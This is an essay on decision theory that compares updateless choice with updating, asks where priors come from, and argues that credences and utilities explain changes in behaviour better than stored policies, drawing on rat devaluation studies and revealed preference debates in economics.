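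In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to leaving the $1,000. He draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you at different times as different decision-makers who happen to share most of their values. Before you see the boxes, you would like your later self to take only one, and you should force her to if you can, but intending it doesn't force her. When she sees the million, she knows nothing she does can make it more likely to be there, so she should take both. DiGiovanni thinks it begs the question to say that the policy of taking only one box makes more money, because it does so only from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know what the boxes contain.

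Carlsmith had asked a similar question about a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who can predict the hitchhiker's behaviour will rescue him only if he is going to pay once they reach the city. The hitchhiker would happily rig a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking your mother to burn $5 after you are safely home, because a frail, harmless driver demands it. She values your survival as much as you do, but burning the money won't help you survive.

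The comparison is fair if the later self is a separate decision-maker. But the driver was predicting what the hitchhiker would do, not what his mother would do, and a hitchhiker who is known to reason like DiGiovanni will die in the desert unless he can find something, such as a bomb, that would force him to pay. DiGiovanni agrees that it could be reasonable to convince yourself beforehand that updateless choice is rational. But like the philosophers who judge the disposition and the act separately in Newcomb's original problem, he still thinks the act itself is a mistake.

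They all agree about what is in the boxes but disagree about the standpoint from which to choose. We couldn't describe this disagreement if "she believes the million is there" meant only that she takes a certain box.

### What the procedure still needs

Demski and colleagues write Dai's second version as a single formula. In their notation, slightly simplified, the agent adopts the policy π that maximises

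E*ₚ*(*u* | my policy is π).

Here *p* is the prior, *u* is utility, and E*ₚ* is the expected value under *p*. The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula scores a policy by the utility the agent should expect given that she has it, much as EDT scores an act.

Changing an agent's credences, values or decision theory can change the policy. In counterfactual mugging, paying is best only if the prior probability of heads is below 10/11. Even with a fair coin, someone who would suffer more from losing $10 than she would benefit from gaining $100 should refuse.

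Which policy you choose also depends on how you score policies. Suppose you first think about the transparent boxes after the predictor has filled them but before you look, and let *q* be your credence that the large box is full. The prediction is already fixed, so if you score policies by their causal effects, always taking both boxes is worth $1,000 × *q* more than leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full. You would choose to take both without having updated on anything. So giving up updating doesn't settle the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory.

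The procedure makes one kind of credence unnecessary. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* notes that if you follow the updateless version of EDT, it doesn't matter which anthropic rule you use to form your beliefs. A halfer and a thirder who both follow it will buy the coupon at the same price. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that until Beauty learns whether it is Monday or Tuesday, she can act as if it were both. This avoids the unsettled question of which anthropic rule is right, but it still falls far short of describing her by her policy alone.

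The resulting policy also hides as much as before, because the woman in the house and her sister would end up with the same policy.

### Which prior

Carlsmith worried about where the prior would come from. He asked which credences to use, and what happens if the standpoint from which you choose your commitments already involves anthropic questions.

Armstrong uses the probabilities that an outsider would give, without taking the agent's own existence into account. This works well when the puzzle includes a fair coin. It helps less with the Presumptuous Philosopher, where the even odds come from a stipulation that physics doesn't favour either universe. To estimate how many observers there actually are, we would have to decide what an outsider should think, with no real outsider's view to consult.

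You could instead use a prior from before you had any evidence. Such a prior would have to give some weight to many strange possibilities. *In defense of open-minded UDT* raises the worry that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably fail to learn, because it will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". Suppose your prior gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that, if Omega's coin lands tails, a god will pay you $1,000,000 for being someone who refuses on heads. That adds ½ × 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $50 to the score of refusing, which is more than the $45 you would get from paying, so you will refuse Omega even though you have no evidence that the god exists.

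A commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have this problem too, because someone could start out confident that God rewards people after death for not eating apples. A reasonable prior would solve it in both cases. That seems right, but an agent who updates can at least see that the coin landed heads and then ignore the gods who exist only if it landed tails, while an updateless agent can never ignore them. Likewise, if Omega comes back every day and makes the same offer based on the original toss, the best policy according to the prior is to pay $10 a day for life.

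A more modest answer is to use whatever credences you have when you decide to stop updating. DiGiovanni recommends this to anyone who wants to become updateless. But the result then depends on when you first think of doing so. If Beauty stops updating on Sunday and cares about the total, she will pay up to 67p for Armstrong's coupon. If she is a thirder who first thinks of it after waking, she will start from a probability of 2/3 for tails, still count two purchases on tails, and pay up to 80p. Her starting point then already includes an answer to the anthropic question, which is the sort of case Carlsmith had in mind.

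A reader asked DiGiovanni why he should choose a policy from his present credences rather than from earlier ones. If DiGiovanni had known about updateless choice at fifteen, the reader argued, he would have committed to a policy based on the credences he had then. It was only an accident that he didn't, the reader said, and he could correct it now by acting as if he had. DiGiovanni replied that no earlier self did bind him, so he has no mistake to correct. His answer is consistent, but it won't satisfy someone who adopted updateless choice in order to act on commitments that would have been good to make, whether or not anyone made them.

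Someone who treats the prior as a measure of care can say that it needs no justification, but then, as we have seen, it is hard to call anyone's prior mistaken. Most people would rather say that some priors are more reasonable than others, for instance because they favour simple hypotheses. If we can use such standards to choose a prior, DiGiovanni asks, why can't we also use them to choose how to update? Christiano would answer that the arguments for updating, unlike those for simplicity, are about bets. But then at least one credence, the prior, has to be justified by something other than the bets it leads to.

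## What each description costs when beliefs or values change

A prior may be hard to justify, but we can leave it out of an agent's description only if a policy serves the same purpose without it. To compare how useful the two kinds of description are, we can count how many numbers each requires, first for a task that stays the same and then for one that changes.

### Twenty clues about one dog

When the woman had only a bark to listen for, her two-line policy was shorter than a description of her credences and utilities. Suppose she now checks 20 yes-or-no clues, such as whether there are fresh paw prints on the path and whether the water bowl is empty. We assume that the clues are independent given whether the dog is in the shed, meaning that once we know whether it is there, one clue tells us nothing about the others.

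A table of her policy needs a row for every combination of answers, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. Her credences and utilities take only 45 numbers. One is her prior, 40 are the chances of a "yes" to each clue with and without the dog, and four are the utilities of going and staying in each case.

But we can write the policy more compactly. Let *P* be her credence in the dog after she has checked all the clues. She should go if *P* × gain is greater than (1 − *P*) × loss, where her gain from finding the dog is 7 and her loss from a wasted trip is 3. This means that her odds on the dog, *P*/(1 − *P*), must be greater than loss/gain. By Bayes' rule, those odds are her prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is the chance of the answer she got if the dog is there divided by its chance if the shed is empty. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so she should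 go if

sum of ln(likelihood ratios) > ln(loss/gain) − ln(prior odds).

The right-hand side is the agent's threshold. For the woman, it is ln(3/7) − ln 9 = −0.847 − 2.197, or about −3.04, so she goes unless the clues together favour an empty shed by more than 21 to 1. Her sister has the same policy, but with a prior of 0.1 and payoffs of +63 and −1/3. The sister's threshold is ln(1/189) − ln(1/9) = −5.242 + 2.197, which is also about −3.04.

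Each clue has two likelihood ratios, one for "yes" and one for "no", but she needs only one weight per clue. She can start from the total that 20 noes would give and let each weight be how much a "yes" changes it. The starting total is the same every day, so she can subtract it from the threshold once. That leaves 20 weights and one threshold, or 21 numbers.

For a task that never changes, the policy can be the simplest description. She wouldn't even need likelihoods to find the weights. She could start with guesses, walk down every morning, and adjust the weights after each wrong answer.

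### Someone else feeds the dog

The woman visits partly to feed the dog. If someone else starts feeding it, finding the dog might be worth only 2 to her instead of 7. Her threshold then rises to ln(3/2) − ln 9 = −1.79, so she stays in the house if the clues favour an empty shed by more than 6 to 1.

On a day when they favour it by 10 to 1, her credence in the dog is 9/19, or about 0.47. Going would have been worth about 1.7 when she had to feed the dog, but now it is worth about −0.6.

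Someone who has her credences and utilities can change one number and calculate the new policy. Someone who has only the 21 numbers can tell that the threshold should rise, but not how far, because −3.04 could come from a confident prior and a modest gain or from a doubtful prior and a huge gain. The sisters would need different new thresholds after the same change:

| What changes | The woman's threshold | Her sister's threshold |
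|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.04 | −3.04 |
| Finding the dog is worth 5 less | −1.79 | −2.96 |
| They learn that a coin toss now decides where the dog sleeps | −0.85 | −5.24 |

The weights have the same problem. The chance of a bark is 0.98 if the dog is in the shed and 0.2 if it isn't, which gives the bark a weight of about 5.3. If the neighbours' dog moves away, the 0.2 might fall to 0.02, and the weight should then rise to about 7.8. But many other pairs of probabilities also give a weight of 5.3, so we can't work out the new weight from the old one.

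The policy description stays shorter even if the agent uses the clues for many purposes. For ten purposes, it would need 20 weights and ten thresholds, or 30 numbers, against 81 for her credences and utilities. But whatever her purpose, she would add up the same evidence about the dog and compare the total with that purpose's threshold. Apart from a constant, that total is the logarithm of her odds on the dog, so it would be hard to say why it isn't a degree of belief.

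### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists can test whether an animal stores its responses or works them out from what it expects and wants. They change the value of an outcome, then check whether the animal acts differently before it can learn from the new results.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported two such experiments with hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind without having to press. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, by making them ill after they ate it, and gave the others an aversion to the other food. They then gave all the rats the lever again but withheld the food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

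Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned to press less by using the lever, since no rat had ever pressed it and got food that the rat disliked. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. A rat that had stored only "lever, so press" would have pressed as much as before.

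The rats might instead have found the lever less attractive because they associated it with the food. In 1996, Dickinson and other colleagues tested this with a pole that rats could push one way for one food and the other way for another. When the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that produced it. The pole was the same whichever way they pushed it, so they must have learned which movement produced which food.

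Adams showed in 1982 that the amount of training can change the result. Rats trained with 100 presses for food pressed less after he devalued it. Rats trained with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good, as if they had stored a response. The reward schedule also matters. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported in 1983 that rats were more likely to keep pressing for devalued food if extra presses had earned little extra food during training.

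Brain damage can separate the two kinds of control. In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found that rats with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex kept working for devalued food even after little training, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part stopped working for it even after extensive training. This suggests that a well-trained rat keeps the ability to work out a better response, but that something else usually controls its behaviour.

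Long training doesn't always produce habits, though. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats with two levers, each producing a different food, still pressed less for a devalued food after long training. Rats that had only one lever, and got the second food without having to press for it, didn't press less when the food they worked for was devalued.

The evidence in people is weaker. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty had people press buttons for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but people who had trained for three days didn't. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by similar methods. In 2022, four laboratories published a preregistered study that also found no overall effect of longer training. Some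 exploratory results suggested that the effect depends on how stressed people are, but another study would need to confirm this.

People may well store responses that they can override if they have time. Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, then swapped some of the keys after days of practice. People often pressed the old key when they had to answer very quickly, but pressed the right one when they had a little longer. This could explain why many experiments that let people take their time don't find habits.

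Even an animal that plans may not know what something is worth to it. Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a new food, then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger didn't make them press more unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, the woman might find out that a visit is worth 2 and not 7 only by going down and finding that the dog has already eaten.

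Someone who believes only in policies can still describe the briefly trained rats by the rule "press, unless this food has made you ill". But the experimenters never rewarded any rat for following that rule, so we would have to explain where it came from.

### Planning and stored values

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation for why control passes from one process to the other. One process plans by searching the possible consequences of each act, using a model of what leads to what. The other stores a single number for each act, a running estimate of its reward, and chooses the act with the highest number.

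Suppose a press brings a pellet 80% of the time and the pellet is worth 10 to the rat. Both processes assign a press a value of 8. If illness changes the pellet's worth to −5, the planner can immediately calculate that a press is worth −4, but the stored number is still 8. If the rat moves that number a tenth of the way towards each new result, the number will take about 11 presses, on average, to fall below zero. When the experimenters withhold the food, the stored number falls towards zero in the same way whether or not the food is still good.

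The stored number would also be 8 if a press had a 10% chance of bringing something worth 80, so the rat can't use it to work out what a press is worth when only the chance or only the food changes.

According to Daw, Niv and Dayan, the brain estimates how uncertain each process is and relies on the more certain one. Early in training, planning is more reliable because the animal can reuse what it has learned about each step, while the stored numbers come from only a few trials. With more training the stored numbers become accurate, but planning still introduces errors because its calculation is long, so the brain switches to the stored numbers. This explains Adams's result and why animals keep planning in more complicated tasks, where they have had less practice at each act.

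Later work found a less clear division between planning and relying on stored values. In 2011, Daw and other colleagues gave people a two-stage task in which planners and people who relied on stored values would respond differently to an unusual result. People's choices showed signs of both, and so did activity in a part of the brain that researchers had associated with stored values. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare later found that almost everyone planned when the instructions were clearer, so some of the apparent reliance on stored values may have come from misunderstanding the task.

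In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued that habits don't need stored values. In their model, an act becomes habitual through repetition alone. If they are right, a habit is closer to a pure policy than Daw, Niv and Dayan supposed.

An animal could also store something in between, learning how often each act leads to each outcome in the long run and keeping the value of the outcomes separate. It would then adjust immediately if an outcome became worth less, but only slowly if one of the steps on the way started to lead somewhere else. Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change in 2017 and found that they adjusted better to changes in reward than to changes in where the steps led. A mind can therefore keep its values separate from its beliefs and still combine its beliefs about individual steps into a single long-run estimate.

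### What to say to someone who disagrees

The distinction also helps when two people disagree about what to do. Suppose neither of the woman's brothers will walk down to the shed after a bark. The first has the same utilities as she does, but his prior was 0.05, and the bark raised his credence only to about 0.2. The second is as confident as she is that the dog is there, but he has a bad knee, so going is worth −1 to him even if he finds the dog.

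She tells them both that the neighbours' dog has been at a kennel all week, so the chance of hearing a bark if the shed is empty is only 0.02. The first brother's credence rises to 0.72, and he gets his coat. The second doesn't move, and no further evidence about the dog will persuade him. If she wants him to come, she should lend him a stick or offer to bring the dog to the house.

Their full policies would show some of this, because the first brother goes when enough of the 20 clues point to the dog and the second never goes. She could infer from that which brother to show evidence to. But the stick isn't one of the clues, so a list of responses to the clues wouldn't suggest it.

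The sister is a harder case because her choices give nobody a reason to argue with her. Suppose she learns from a diary that the dog sleeps in the shed nine nights out of ten, and she raises her prior from 0.1 to 0.9. Her utilities are still 63 and −1/3, but her threshold falls to −7.44, so she will now walk down unless the clues favour an empty shed by about 1,700 to 1. Silence favours it by only 40 to 1, so she will go out on quiet nights, when she used to stay in.

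Correcting her belief has made her behave less like the woman, because her low credence had been compensating for the enormous value she puts on finding the dog. If her family think she now spends too many evenings in the garden, more facts about where the dog sleeps won't help. They would have to criticise her aim, perhaps by pointing out that she never enjoys these visits as much as she expects, or that she is neglecting her children. She may reject the criticism, but it would at least address the value behind her behaviour. Someone who knew only her policy before she read the diary wouldn't have known there was anything to discuss.

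### Economics without minds

Economists have argued about similar questions since at least 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to do without utility because it seemed impossible to measure. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that suitable conditions on a person's choices imply the same things about what she buys as a theory of utility does. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict other choices. In revealed preference theory, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee only describes what she chooses or would choose.

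Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). They argued that only choices are evidence for or against an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, economics couldn't describe any difference between the woman and her sister.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist whose only evidence is choices can still have a theory about the beliefs and preferences that produced them. Dietrich and List also see no reason to exclude other evidence, such as what people say, since sciences often find new ways to observe things.

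They also argue that we should provisionally accept that beliefs and preferences are real. The best economic theories contain functions that play the role of beliefs and preferences. In other sciences, we accept that something exists if our best theories can't be true without it, which is why physicists believed in the Higgs boson before they found it. If economics is a normal science, we should treat its theories the same way unless we doubt the theories themselves.

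The weak point is the comparison with physics. Dietrich and List borrow their account of how a theory fits the evidence from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thought we could accept a theory while believing only its claims about observable things. Their argument also establishes less than it may seem to. They say a theory is committed only to what all its acceptable interpretations have in common. If the theory allows state-dependent utilities, the acceptable interpretations include both the woman's numbers and her sister's, which have in common only that there is *some* credence in the dog.

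Dietrich and List give a better argument, using an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest choosing between a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples explains both choices, but he isn't being irrational. He may be following a rule against taking the largest apple, or he may want his hosts to think well of him. Both explanations fit what he did at dinner, but they predict different choices if he finds the apples in the kitchen when nobody is looking. A strict behaviourist can add what he does in the kitchen to the list of choices, but we know to look there because the two explanations differ.

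### Thoma's defence of the economists

Critics of revealed preference theory often say that we can't infer what someone prefers without knowing what she believes. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado, we shouldn't conclude that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must consider beliefs when they describe options, but denies that they must therefore treat preferences as mental states. Sam chose what she took to be avocado, but her preference can still be just a pattern in her choices among options described as she sees them. As Beck explains the proposal, the description must be consistent with the agent's beliefs and include any feature that would change her choice if she thought it was present or absent.

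Beck objects that the features that change a person's choice are just the ones her motives respond to, so economists would be using information about her motives under another name. Thoma could reply that economists can find out which features matter by varying what people believe and watching what they choose, without any theory of motives. That seems right, but a description that relies on beliefs is no longer a description by choice alone. If Sam's degree of confidence counts as one of her beliefs, such a description may even distinguish the sisters. After a bark, the woman would be choosing a walk with a 98% chance of finding the dog, and her sister a walk with a 35% chance. Thoma might not accept this, since elsewhere she argues for a behavioural reading of probabilities too.

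*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) gives the best case for describing people by their choices. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and economists also apply decision theory to rats and pigeons. The same mathematics works for all these people and animals if their choices are consistent. An economist who had to say what was going on in each mind would either make mistakes or be unable to apply the theory to many of them.

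Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary desires. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her preferences consistent, we have to say she prefers coffee on a day without a meeting, and perhaps coffee on such a day when there is enough left for her flatmate. She probably thought about none of this when she poured the coffee. She acted on simpler attitudes, such as liking the taste. Thoma thinks economists should use "preference" for the pattern of choices, and infer the simpler attitudes from it.

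On this view, the woman in the house can believe in her dog and love it. Thoma claims that the utilities in the model aren't themselves her desires. That fits the shed example, where the 7 didn't represent only her affection.

Beck answers that treating preferences as mental states needn't involve much psychology. If we identify a mental state by what it does, as functionalists do, then someone who thinks hard and someone who hardly thinks at all can have the same preference. He also points out that a utility function that only describes choices can miss what produces them. Suppose we see the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea describes everything she has done. If it is also supposed to describe whatever produces her choices, it is wrong even before the first meeting, because a meeting would make her choose tea. But an economist who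 counts what she would choose as part of her preferences can also call the function wrong, and neither the economist nor Beck would know that she would choose tea without more evidence.

Another complaint is that "she chose coffee because she prefers coffee" explains nothing if preferring coffee is just choosing it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the complaint rests on the wrong view of explanation, since we can also explain things by showing that they fit a common pattern. That is a good answer for someone who wants to see what thousands of purchases have in common, but it is less helpful for predicting what will happen if we change one of the causes.

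The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people change their expectations when the policy changes. If a government has kept inflation low for years, a record of what people saved may fit many combinations of what they expected and what they wanted. The record is enough to predict their savings while nothing changes. But to predict what they will do when the government announces that it will let inflation rise, an economist has to identify which part of their saving came from expecting low inflation.
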